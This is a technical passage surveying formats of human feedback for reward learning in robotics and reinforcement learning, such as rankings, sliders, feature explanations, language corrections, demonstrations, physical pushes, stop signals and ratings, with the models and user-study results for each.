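If the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person puts A first 67% of the time and then B ahead of C 73% of the time, so they give the correct ranking about 49% of the time.

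A ranking of K trajectories implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise answers, which is 3 for three trajectories, 10 for five and 15 for six. These answers overlap, because putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A ranking of six trajectories carries at most 9.5 bits, so a learner that counts its 15 pairs as separate answers will be overconfident. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits the Plackett–Luce formula in one version and splits each ranking into pairs in the other. Its rankings come from an AI model that interprets images, so they give no evidence about how well people rank.

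The extra bits also take the person more work. Sorting six clips can take ten pairwise judgements, even with the most efficient method. Ranking does reduce viewing, since ten separate comparisons could mean watching 20 clips instead of six, but the person has to keep all six in mind.

Rankings can also reveal that users have different preferences when pairwise answers can't. Suppose half of a robot's users rank three shelves A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, and the robot doesn't know who gave which answer. Every pairwise question then splits evenly, as it would if users were indifferent. But B never comes first in the rankings, which would be very unlikely if users were indifferent. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of information to learn several reward functions at once, along with the share of answers that comes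 from each. An earlier theorem guarantees that rankings of K items can separate M reward functions if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, so the guarantee covers two functions only when each ranking has at least six items.

Myers and colleagues tested this on real people. In Lunar Lander, 24 participants ranked sets of six clips, with instructions in each question to favour either a soft landing or staying in the air. The learner didn't know which instruction they had received. Another 26 people, working in pairs with possibly different tastes, ranked clips of a Fetch robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. Each learner got 15 rankings. Choosing the sets by information gain took about 35% fewer questions than choosing them at random in Lunar Lander, and about 10% fewer in the banana task. The study used only rankings, so it shows that people can supply them but not that they work better than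 pairwise comparisons. Myers and colleagues warn that long rankings might take too much time.

A learner can also build a ranking from ordinary comparisons. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps a sorted list and places each new trajectory by asking whether it is better than, worse than or equal to ones already there. If each question halves the remaining part of the list, sorting 100 trajectories takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairs. The same number of independent comparisons could have covered over a thousand different trajectories, so the sorted list gives less variety. One wrong answer early in the search also puts a trajectory in the wrong half of the list, and therefore on the wrong side of many others.

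### How much better

The "about equal" option is the simplest way to record a degree of preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) has the same form, and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. If δ = 1 and A's reward is three units higher than B's, the person picks A 88% of the time, B 2% of the time and "about equal" 10% of the time. From a tie, the learner can infer that the weights lie near the plane where the two rewards are equal. Offering the "about equal" option also makes the other answers stronger evidence, because someone who could have called it a tie and didn't has probably noticed a real difference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tested the option only on simulated teachers. The model gets complicated with more than two trajectories, since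 the person has to specify which ones are tied.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replace the three buttons with a slider between the two trajectories. Its position ψ runs from −1 (strongly prefer B) to 1 (strongly prefer A). A person who never errs sets it at

ψ = [R(A) − R(B)] / g

and pushes it to the end whenever the difference exceeds g. People differ in how readily they go to the end, so Wilde and colleagues write g as a fraction α of the largest difference between any two trajectories and have the learner infer α along with the weights.

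In the earlier coffee robot example, run A stays one unit further from the laptop and passes two units closer to the user. If the person chooses A, the learner can infer only that w₁ − 2w₂ is at least zero. If g is 2 and the person instead puts the slider halfway towards A, the learner gets the equation w₁ − 2w₂ = 1, which confines the weights to a line rather than one side of a line. Even a slider at the end gives a tighter inequality than choosing A. So for a person who never errs and a fixed set of questions, the slider's worst-case error is no larger than the choice's.

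Real users are not so exact, so the full model adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to the slider position and rounds the result to the nearest step. In a simulated driving task with ten features, the learned weights were closer to the true ones when simulated teachers used a slider than when they used three buttons. After 20 questions, the slider improved alignment by about 0.1 over the buttons, whether the learner chose its pairs by information gain, by maximum regret or at random.

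Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies in which people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. The robot's trajectories differed in the drink, the height and speed of the arm, the direction of a pan handle, and whether the arm passed over the pan. Participants answered ten questions in each format. The pairs were chosen at random for 18 people and by information gain for 14 others. The first group also answered ten slider questions chosen by information gain. The prediction score is the log-likelihood of ten further slider answers, so a number closer to zero is better. The other rows are ratings out of five.

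| Measure | Random pairs, slider | Random pairs, three-way choice | Information gain, slider | Information gain, three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Fit of the final trajectory | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The researchers tested six hypotheses. They expected the slider to speed up learning and information gain to work better than random pairs, and the prediction scores supported both (p < 0.001). Evidence that people preferred the trajectories learned through information gain was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The researchers also expected people to prefer the trajectories learned from the slider, but those differences were not significant and pointed in opposite directions in the two studies. They expected the slider to feel as easy as the buttons, but it did not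 (p < 0.01). They also expected it to feel more expressive, but found no significant difference.

So the slider helped the learner predict answers but didn't measurably improve the behaviour that users got. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good way to serve a drink, and that the slider's extra information concerned the ranking of worse trajectories. The test may also have favoured the slider, because it consisted of slider answers and half the learners had trained on slider answers. But when the researchers repeated the first study's analysis with a test of three slider answers and three button answers, the slider still did better (p < 0.05).

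Researchers may also be able to infer how strong a preference is without asking. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a psychological model in which evidence for an option builds up until the person decides, so people choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Response time is a noisy signal, since people also slow down when they are distracted. Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore uses only relative differences in such signals to rank comparisons by how strong the preference probably was. This helped reward models learn from fewer answers, but the response times in his tests were simulated, and his language-model test used agreement between annotators instead.

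### Asking why

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) follow each comparison by asking which feature was most responsible for the preference. Suppose the coffee robot's run A is one unit further from the laptop than run B and two units further from the user. Anyone who values both distances will pick A, so the learner can't infer from the choice alone how the person weighs them against each other. If the person then names distance from the laptop, the learner can infer that one unit of it matters at least as much as two units of distance from the user, or w₁ ≥ 2w₂.

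The model is another noisy-rational choice, this time among features:

P(f) = exp(β_f · w_f · |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β_f · w_i · |ΔΦ_i|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in feature f, w_f is that feature's weight, and β_f is a separate rationality coefficient for reasons. Basu and colleagues treat the choice of trajectory and the choice of feature as independent given the reward function, so someone can misjudge which trajectory is better and still name the feature that matters most.

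They tested the format on driving, with seven features such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulation, feature queries gave more accurate weights and lower regret than comparisons alone, with both error-free and noisy teachers. Ten students who had driven for at least a year then answered 20 queries in each format and compared the trajectories that the two learned reward functions produced in ten new traffic situations. The students chose the trajectory from the reward function learned with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on how well it matched what they wanted and what they would expect, whether they would ride in the car, and how it balanced safety and efficiency.

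This is a better result than the slider's, because people preferred the behaviour itself. But the comparison was slightly uneven, because both learners got 20 queries and a query with a reason asks for two answers. Basu and colleagues did not report how long either kind of query took, though participants said they didn't mind the extra work. The format also depends on features that ordinary people can understand, which rules out most features that a neural network learns.

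### Choosing among reward functions

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), a person chooses among candidate reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy flights for her, and she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the right flight from those on sale, a $7 nonstop. Because the program hasn't picked an overnight flight so far, she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one the next time.

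An active learner could offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. She would want neither, but if she chose the $8 flight, that would show that she dislikes flying overnight. A designer who reports only the best reward function never gives this kind of information about worse options.

The probability that the person picks a candidate w rises exponentially with the true reward of the behaviour it produces:

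P(w | r) ∝ exp(β · E[r(ξ)])

where ξ is what the program does when it optimises w. Alice can answer by looking at the flights, without interpreting any weights. In this respect the query is a comparison of trajectories, with the difference that each trajectory is the best one for some reward function and so makes more sense than a random one.

Mindermann and colleagues varied the number of candidates in simulations of flight shopping and a small grid world. The learner gained more from the first question when the set was larger. But after as few as five questions, small sets led to lower regret in new environments than the full list of 10,000 candidates. Someone who never errs gives the same answer every time they see the full list, whereas comparing pairs can eventually reveal the person's whole ranking. The researchers suggest that future work could start with large sets and move to small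 ones.

In a second version, the learner fixes most of the weights and the person sets the remaining few. Mindermann and colleagues call these feature queries too, although the person gives numbers rather than reasons. Having the person set one weight at a time was effective. Even when the questions used only weighted sums, the learner could infer a reward function with hundreds of interactions between features.

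Simulated teachers gave every answer, and the learner knew exactly how noisy they were. Mindermann and colleagues assumed that people answer just as well when the set is large, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Setting weights may also be harder than it sounds. The practitioners whom Muslimani, Du and colleagues studied changed theirs more than 40 times on average, but they had to balance eight weights at once, and setting one or two may be much easier.

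### Saying it in words

Comparative language lets people name a feature without choosing from a list. The robot shows one trajectory and the person types a change, such as "move farther from the stove". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) introduced the method. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended it so that the robot can choose which trajectory to show.

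The robot first has to learn what the words mean. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, A and B, with a sentence that describes how B differs from A, such as "move faster". They train one neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another to turn the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training pushes ψ to point in the same direction as φ_B − φ_A. Adding the ψ for "move faster" to any trajectory's φ then gives the list for an imaginary faster trajectory, φ + ψ.

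The learner then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to infer from each sentence that the person prefers the imaginary trajectory both to the one shown and to the results of other sentences they could have typed. Someone who mentions the stove presumably thinks that moving away from it would help more than moving faster would. The second comparison again depends on a choice set, which the learner may guess wrongly. A person might mention the stove only because it came to mind first. Using both comparisons worked better in simulation than using either alone, but the simulated teachers were programmed to favour the most valuable change.

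Ten people tested the language format against ordinary comparisons on a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without hitting a pan. They gave 20 answers in each format to randomly chosen trajectories, and half started with language. After every five answers, they rated the trajectory that scored highest under the reward learned so far. Ratings over the whole session were higher with language (p < 0.05), and scores in the final survey averaged 23.9% higher.

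Language also took 11.3% less time per answer, including typing. People saved time by watching one clip instead of two and by not having to choose between nearly equal clips, so the difference would probably shrink with shorter clips. Typing times varied a lot between people. Nine of the ten participants called language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight called comparisons convenient, compared with six for language. They had all practised giving language feedback in an earlier study, which may have improved the results for language.

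Hirota and colleagues ran another study with ten people in which the robot chose its trajectories by information gain. Survey scores were 8.31% higher than with random selection, but the difference in ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant. With only 32 trajectories and 20 questions, random selection would have covered most of the trajectories anyway.

Time per answer does not include the preparation, which comparisons do not need. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and the robot can handle only objects and changes like those in that collection.

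### More room for misunderstanding

In all three studies with people that compared a richer answer format with a simpler one, the richer format led to better predictions or better-liked behaviour. Richer answers are harder to interpret than a click, however, because the learner also has to account for how far a person tends to push a slider or what they mean by "careful". Errors in interpretation might cancel the benefit of the extra information, and the studies with people do sometimes show more noise or effort with richer formats.

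Slider answers were very noisy. In a pilot with three people, Wilde and colleagues found that σ = 0.35 fitted the answers best. At that level, someone who means to put the slider at 0.5 would end up below 0.15 or above 0.85 about a third of the time. They take this high noise as a sign that the model may be wrong. Yet their main studies used the same noise level, and the slider still gave better predictions. The side of the slider a person chooses also shows which trajectory they prefer, as a simple choice would, and a learner set for high noise gives less weight to the exact position. In simulations with σ = 0.3, the slider kept its lead in finding the weights but lost almost all of its lead in predicting answers.

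The evidence on asking for reasons goes against the objection. In a small pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated that β for the comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared and 5.65 when they also explained. For two trajectories one unit of reward apart, people would choose correctly 83% of the time at the lower value and more than 99% of the time at the higher one. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully, and participants thought it did. The other explanation is that the learner had picked easier pairs that differed in only a few features, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

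Basu and colleagues also simulated teachers whose reasons were much less reliable than the learner assumed. The comparisons in this test had no errors. As the reasons approached random guessing, performance fell to about the level of comparisons alone, but not below it. Learning improved further when simulated teachers could say "I don't know" if no feature stood out. Surprisingly, the learner did far worse when it took that option into account in choosing its questions. The researchers tentatively attribute this to volume removal.

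Language is the format that leaves the most room for misreading. In Hirota and colleagues' two simulated tasks, the trained networks matched a new sentence to the right direction of change 84.9% and 82.9% of the time. Each of those sentences described a single feature. Real remarks can be vaguer, and Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as one that their method can't yet handle. People still preferred the results from language to those from comparisons, but the task had only three features to talk about.

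For rankings and for choices among reward functions, the objection is untested. A simulated teacher answers by the same formula that the learner uses to interpret its answers, so misunderstanding can't arise unless the researchers build it in. Researchers could test the objection by assigning people the same preferences and having them answer in different formats. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) uses a design like this for reasons and words. Its participants learned to score mushrooms by a given reward function. One group then answered plain comparisons, another answered comparisons with a preference for each feature, and a third answered queries that also included a description in words. Because the researchers set the reward function, they could check the answers against it.

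## Showing and correcting: demonstrations, corrections and stop signals

People can answer comparisons, rankings and questions about reasons by watching clips. To give a demonstration, correction or stop signal, they have to perform the task or intervene in it. This usually takes more effort, but it lets them show the machine behaviour that might never have appeared in a comparison.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. A simpler method, imitation, copies what the person did in each situation. The copied action may be wrong when conditions change, whereas a reward function can still identify a better one. Baur and colleagues tested this by increasing the gravity and wind in Lunar Lander after learning had finished. The imitating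 program got much worse, while programs retrained under the new conditions, using a reward function learned earlier from demonstrations, held up considerably better. All the demonstrations were simulated.

### One demonstration, many choices

Modelling a demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories is impractical for long tasks, so Baur and colleagues use a common alternative that treats each step as a choice:

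P(ξ | R) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The product runs over each state s in the demonstration and the action a that the person took there. The sum runs over every action b available in that state. Q(s, a) is the action value, the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. A detour can therefore have a high action value even if it earns nothing at first.

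Suppose a delivery robot on a straight road loses one point per step until it reaches its destination, and a person steers it there in five steps. Each step the wrong way would lose two extra points, one for the wasted step and one for undoing it. With β = 1, the person goes the right way 88% of the time, so the probability of all five correct steps is 53%. If the person didn't care where the robot went, the probability of the same five steps would be 3%. The demonstration therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about the destination by about 17. A comparison could at most double those odds, because someone who didn't care would give the same answer half the time.

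If the person never errs, each step of a demonstration shows that Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for the chosen action a and every alternative b. Ten steps with five possible actions each give 40 inequalities, though many of them overlap, while a comparison gives one. This is why demonstrations left the smallest feasible set when Larian and colleagues allowed only five queries per format.

The step-by-step formula requires extra computation, because Q depends on the reward function and the learner has to plan again for every candidate reward. Baur and colleagues avoid this replanning by training a second neural network to estimate Q alongside the reward. In small grid worlds, their method needed about a thirtieth of the computing time of a standard sampling method that replans.

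Demonstrations can work very well in tasks where reward is rare. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a program trained on the true reward, Baur and colleagues' learner scored 95 in one such grid world after a single demonstration. In Lunar Lander it scored 116 after 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations were the best single format in both tasks, but ratings were better for balancing a pole on a cart. The teachers were again simulated and knew how to do the task.

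### What a demonstration leaves open

The main weakness of demonstrations is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which a person shows a robot how to put a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

More demonstrations at the same table may not settle the question. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some changes to a reward function, such as changing the reward of a state that nobody can reach, do not affect the best behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there can detect them. Demonstrations in as few as two environments can remove the ambiguity if the environments differ in the right ways.

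Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited answers in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, whether the answers are demonstrations or any other format. In one of their examples, two grid worlds have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward function learned from the first layout also works in the second, but one learned from the second may fail in the first.

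Demonstrations also give little information about places the expert avoids or has no reason to visit. An expert who walks around a swamp shows that crossing it is worse than the detour, but not how much worse. After two simulated demonstrations in a grid of 100 squares, Baur and colleagues' learner was fairly certain about the reward along the expert's paths but uncertain about large areas elsewhere.

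Repeated demonstrations from the same starting point tend to follow the same path and provide the same information. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid world has a goal, mud, water and lava with unknown penalties, and a "jail" square that nobody can leave. A demonstration that starts in jail therefore gives no information about the penalties. An older rule for choosing starting points selected the jail every time, so the system learned nothing.

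Finally, some robots are hard to steer, so people may move them in ways they don't intend. The closest evidence comes from short pushes rather than full demonstrations. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), 12 people corrected a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup by pushing it. Some pushes changed the cup's angle or height in the wrong direction, which taught the robot the opposite of what they wanted.

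### Asking for the right demonstration

A learner can reduce some of this ambiguity by choosing where the next demonstration starts. The older rule picked starting points where the expert's actions were hard to predict. This fails in the jail example, where every action is equally good, so the expert acts at random and never becomes more predictable. Volume removal has the same flaw when it favours a pair of identical trajectories.

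Bajgar and colleagues use information gain instead, which subtracts the uncertainty caused by the expert's randomness. For each starting point, the learner draws reward functions from its posterior and simulates the demonstrations an expert would give under each. It then picks the starting point whose demonstration should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. With simulated experts in two kinds of grid world, the learner learned more about the reward and behaved better using this rule than using random requests or the older rule.

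They also tested whether to request a whole demonstration or just the best action in one state. A whole demonstration was more informative than a single action. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner did better still when it could request the same total number of actions in separately chosen states. This makes sense, since much of a demonstration covers states where the learner can already predict what the expert will do. But single actions may not be easier for people to provide. Bajgar and colleagues point out that driving for a while in a simulator can be much more natural than labelling many unrelated snapshots.

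Villin and colleagues also let the learner choose the environment. A robotics laboratory can often change the weight or position of an object for less than it would pay a skilled operator for another demonstration. Their learner first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward function. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would give the most information about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward function that worked equally well across environments. The method assumes that the features are known and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. The guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this standard.

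Other researchers have varied what the learner knows and what it tries to reduce:

- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) requests demonstrations where the model is most uncertain. In 200 simulated runs on randomly generated problems, every version of this rule learned faster than random requests.
- *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) focuses on how badly the learned behaviour might turn out, rather than on uncertainty about the reward function as such.
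- *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops the assumption that the learner knows how its environment works, so the learner has to explore while it questions the expert.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that as long as the learner has a significant chance of making a poor choice somewhere, there is a state where watching the expert should provide at least a certain amount of information. This minimum is tiny; in a world with 36 states and five actions, it is never more than about six millionths of a bit. The proof therefore shows that the learner can always make progress, but gives almost no indication of how fast.

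### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that assumes its demonstrations are nearly optimal may copy the demonstrator's mistakes. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a ranking of imperfect demonstrations instead. It trains a neural network with the Bradley–Terry model to give higher-ranked demonstrations more reward. If the better demonstrations get further through a game, the network can learn to reward progress, and a program trained on that reward may get further than any demonstrator. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the resulting programs often beat the best demonstration. The demonstrations in the main experiments came from partly trained programs, not people.

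The method's successor, D-REX, from the same year, removes the extra work of ranking the demonstrations. It trains a program to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the program's actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This is reasonable if the demonstrator is competent, since random changes to competent behaviour usually make it worse.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a similar idea for robot arms. Its method makes altered copies of each demonstration and trains a neural network to give the original more reward than the copies. The network needs no list of features, so people can teach tasks that the robot's designers did not anticipate. But ranking the original above its copies doesn't show how to improve on the original, so the person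 can also rank the robot's own attempts.

### What a push means

Mehta and Losey describe demonstrations as giving the outline of a task and corrections as refining the details. A person correcting a robot changes only the part that is wrong and leaves the robot to do the rest.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) treat a person's push on a robot arm as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. Robot arms that work near people are often programmed to treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If that path carries a mug too high, the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

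A push acts at one moment, so the robot first has to work out what whole trajectory the person wants. It takes its planned trajectory, ξ_R, and bends it:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U

U contains the force of the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times. The matrix A links each point on the trajectory to its neighbours, so multiplying by A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the trajectory. Without those links, the push would move only one point. μ sets how far the trajectory bends.

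The robot then assumes that people favour trajectories with high reward but don't want to push harder than they have to:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The λ term stands for the person's effort. It explains why someone might make a small improvement and stop there. After an approximation that makes the formula easy to compute, the logarithm of this probability depends on the weights only through w · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]. Bajcsy and colleagues combine it with a bell-shaped prior around the robot's initial weights. The most probable weights then follow a simple rule:

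new w = old w + α · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If the bent trajectory stays further from the laptop than the planned one, the weight on that distance goes up. The constant α sets the size of the change. The robot then plans a new trajectory with the new weights and follows it during the same run. To update this quickly, the robot gives up a full posterior over the weights and keeps only its best guess.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people with technical backgrounds, using a seven-jointed arm. The robot carried a cup at a bad angle in one task, too high above the table in another, and over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the trajectory they wanted and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. Participants used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it treated pushes as disturbances.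 The learning arm also came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each measure). On a seven-point scale for how well the arm understood what they wanted, participants rated the learning arm 5.1 and the other arm 1.7.

Participants didn't find it more predictable, though. One thought that a hard enough push made the robot "fall into another mode". The study is good evidence that robots should learn from pushes rather than ignore them, but it doesn't show that corrections are better than other formats. The robot also had only one unknown weight to learn in each task.

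When several weights are unknown, the robot also has to infer which effects of a push were intentional. Suppose a push moves the coffee robot's path two units further from the laptop but lowers the cup's uprightness by half a unit. With α = 0.1, the weight on laptop distance rises by 0.2 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.05. The robot now gives slightly less priority to avoiding spills, which the person may not have intended.

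Losey and colleagues' remedy is to update only the weight whose feature changed most. They compared this with updating every weight at once in a 12-person study with two tasks. When both the cup's height and its angle needed fixing, the robot learned more accurate weights by updating one at a time (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, it learned the height less accurately that way (p < 0.001). In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. How long and how hard people pushed didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

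Both methods also treat each push as separate evidence. According to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), this loses information, because people often need several connected corrections to fix one behaviour. For instance, someone might push the arm away from the laptop and then straighten the cup that the push had tilted. Taken alone, the second push seems to correct the robot's plan rather than the effect of the first push.

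In a more recent proposal, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot replays a trajectory unchanged while the person moves objects in the scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the problem. Pushing the arm away from the laptop would also have changed the length of the path, the arm's posture and its distance from everything else on the table.

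Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop beside a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. None of their models could use the arm's movements to learn that only the laptop mattered. One model learned this when the laptop was moved instead, but it relied on hand-built measurements of the arm's position relative to each object. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is not yet known whether ordinary users would find moving objects natural. It is also hard to see how users would move a heavy table, although the objects in this system are virtual and easy to move.

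### What a stop signal reveals

A stop signal asks the least of the person. Its timing matters, because it suggests which part of the behaviour was unacceptable. Baur and colleagues model it by adding up the machine's mistakes. The mistake at step t is the difference in action value between the best action and the one the machine took:

Δₜ = max Q(sₜ, b) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The chance that the person stops the machine at step τ, if they haven't already, is

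h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ)

where the sum covers every step up to τ. Here λ sets how unforgiving the person is, and is unrelated to the λ for effort in corrections. The number ρ, which is at most one, makes old mistakes count for less. The probability that the stop comes exactly at step τ is the chance of no earlier stop times the chance of one now:

P(stop at τ) = [1 − h(1)] · [1 − h(2)] · … · [1 − h(τ − 1)] · h(τ)

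Suppose the delivery robot takes two steps towards its destination and then three steps away from it, and each step away is a mistake worth two points. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the person stops the robot after the first wrong step 33% of the time, after the second 30%, and after the third 19%. The other 18% of the time, the person lets it take all five steps. Letting the robot continue is also evidence, because the longer the person does so, the less likely it is that the robot is making serious mistakes.

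Taken literally, the formula assigns zero probability to a stop before the first mistake. An accidental stop during perfect behaviour would therefore rule out the true reward function, just as a wrong answer does with hard cuts.

The formula also poorly predicts the behaviour of people who look ahead. Suppose a car is speeding towards a wall. Its action values have barely fallen because it still has time to brake, so the formula predicts that the passenger will probably not intervene. Jeon and colleagues' model compares stopping with the trajectory that the machine was about to complete, so it predicts that a stop is very likely if that trajectory ends in the wall. This seems closer to how a nervous passenger behaves, but it assumes that the passenger knows what the car is about to do. Baur and colleagues simulated their stop signals from their own formula, so their results can't show which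 model fits people better.

Under either model, a stop reveals much more about what is bad than about what is good. In Baur and colleagues' grid worlds, stop signals clearly marked the unsafe areas but gave little guidance on where to go instead. Larian and colleagues prove a related limit for the comparison between stopping and carrying on. The two trajectories are identical until the stop, so the comparison can only provide information about features of states and actions on that one trajectory. If someone halts the coffee robot as it swings towards the laptop, the robot can infer that standing still would have been better than continuing. It still doesn't know whether to pass the laptop on the left, pass it on the right, or put the cup down, which a correction or a demonstration would have shown.

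## Scoring one behaviour at a time: ratings against comparisons

A rating lets a person mark behaviour as good or bad after watching only one trajectory, whereas a stop signal can only mark it as bad. The simplest rating is binary approval, in which the person calls a trajectory good or bad. A graded rating uses a short ordered scale, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" or one to five stars. A numeric score uses a scale with many more values, such as 0 to 100.

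Ratings seem to have two advantages over comparisons. A rating with five grades carries up to 2.3 bits from a single clip, while a comparison carries at most one bit from two clips. Ratings also give some idea of how good a clip is in itself. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who compares two terrible clips can't say that both are terrible. But a rating depends on the person's idea of what each grade means, which differs between people and can change over time.

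### From quality to grades

The simplest model of ratings is regression. The learner treats each score s as the trajectory's reward plus some noise, and looks for the reward function that minimises the total squared error:

Σ (R(ξ) − s)²

Regression on ratings assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5, and that one person's 4 means the same as another's.

The ordered-logit model is more flexible. It assumes that a person has a rough sense of a trajectory's quality and that hidden cutpoints divide quality into grades. If cₖ is the cutpoint between grade k and the next grade up, then

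P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [cₖ − R(ξ)]))

The learner estimates the cutpoints along with the reward function, so the grades don't have to be evenly spaced. Suppose there are three grades, the cutpoints are 0 and 2, and β is 1. A trajectory with a reward of 1 is rated "bad" 27% of the time, "neutral" 46% and "good" 27%. A trajectory with a reward of 3 is rated "good" 73% of the time. A generous person has lower cutpoints, and with enough ratings from each person, the learner can estimate each person's cutpoints separately. The cut-off points that Baur and colleagues use for ratings follow the same idea.

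With only two grades there is a single cutpoint c, and the formula becomes

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(ξ) − c]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with c in place of the second trajectory's reward. Binary approval is therefore a comparison between the trajectory and a standard in the person's head, which the learner can't observe. Adding the same amount to every reward and every cutpoint doesn't change the probability of any grade, so ratings measure behaviour relative to the person's standards rather than on an absolute scale.

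### Turning scores into comparisons

If people's comparisons were simply orderings derived from their scores, scores would be at least as informative as comparisons. When someone gives trajectory A 70 points and trajectory B 55, the learner can infer that they prefer A, and it also has the 15-point difference, which it couldn't recover from the ordering alone. The data processing inequality, a theorem, guarantees that processing data, in this case turning scores into an ordering, never adds information about what the data measure.

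In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

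| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequency of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
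| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

People made fewer errors in all seven tasks when they compared items directly than when they scored them. (Search results and taglines have no correct answers, so "error" in those tasks means how often people disagreed.) They also finished sooner when comparing. But the times are for a whole task, and pairing the items may have reduced the number of answers, so one comparison may not have taken less time than one score.

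People can compare two things without scoring each one. Someone can know that New York is further from Los Angeles than from Boston without having any idea of the mileage. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't show that ratings are at least as informative as comparisons, because it applies only when the comparison is computed from the scores. A consistent habit of guessing high can't explain the extra errors in comparisons derived from numerical answers, because each one used two answers from the same person.

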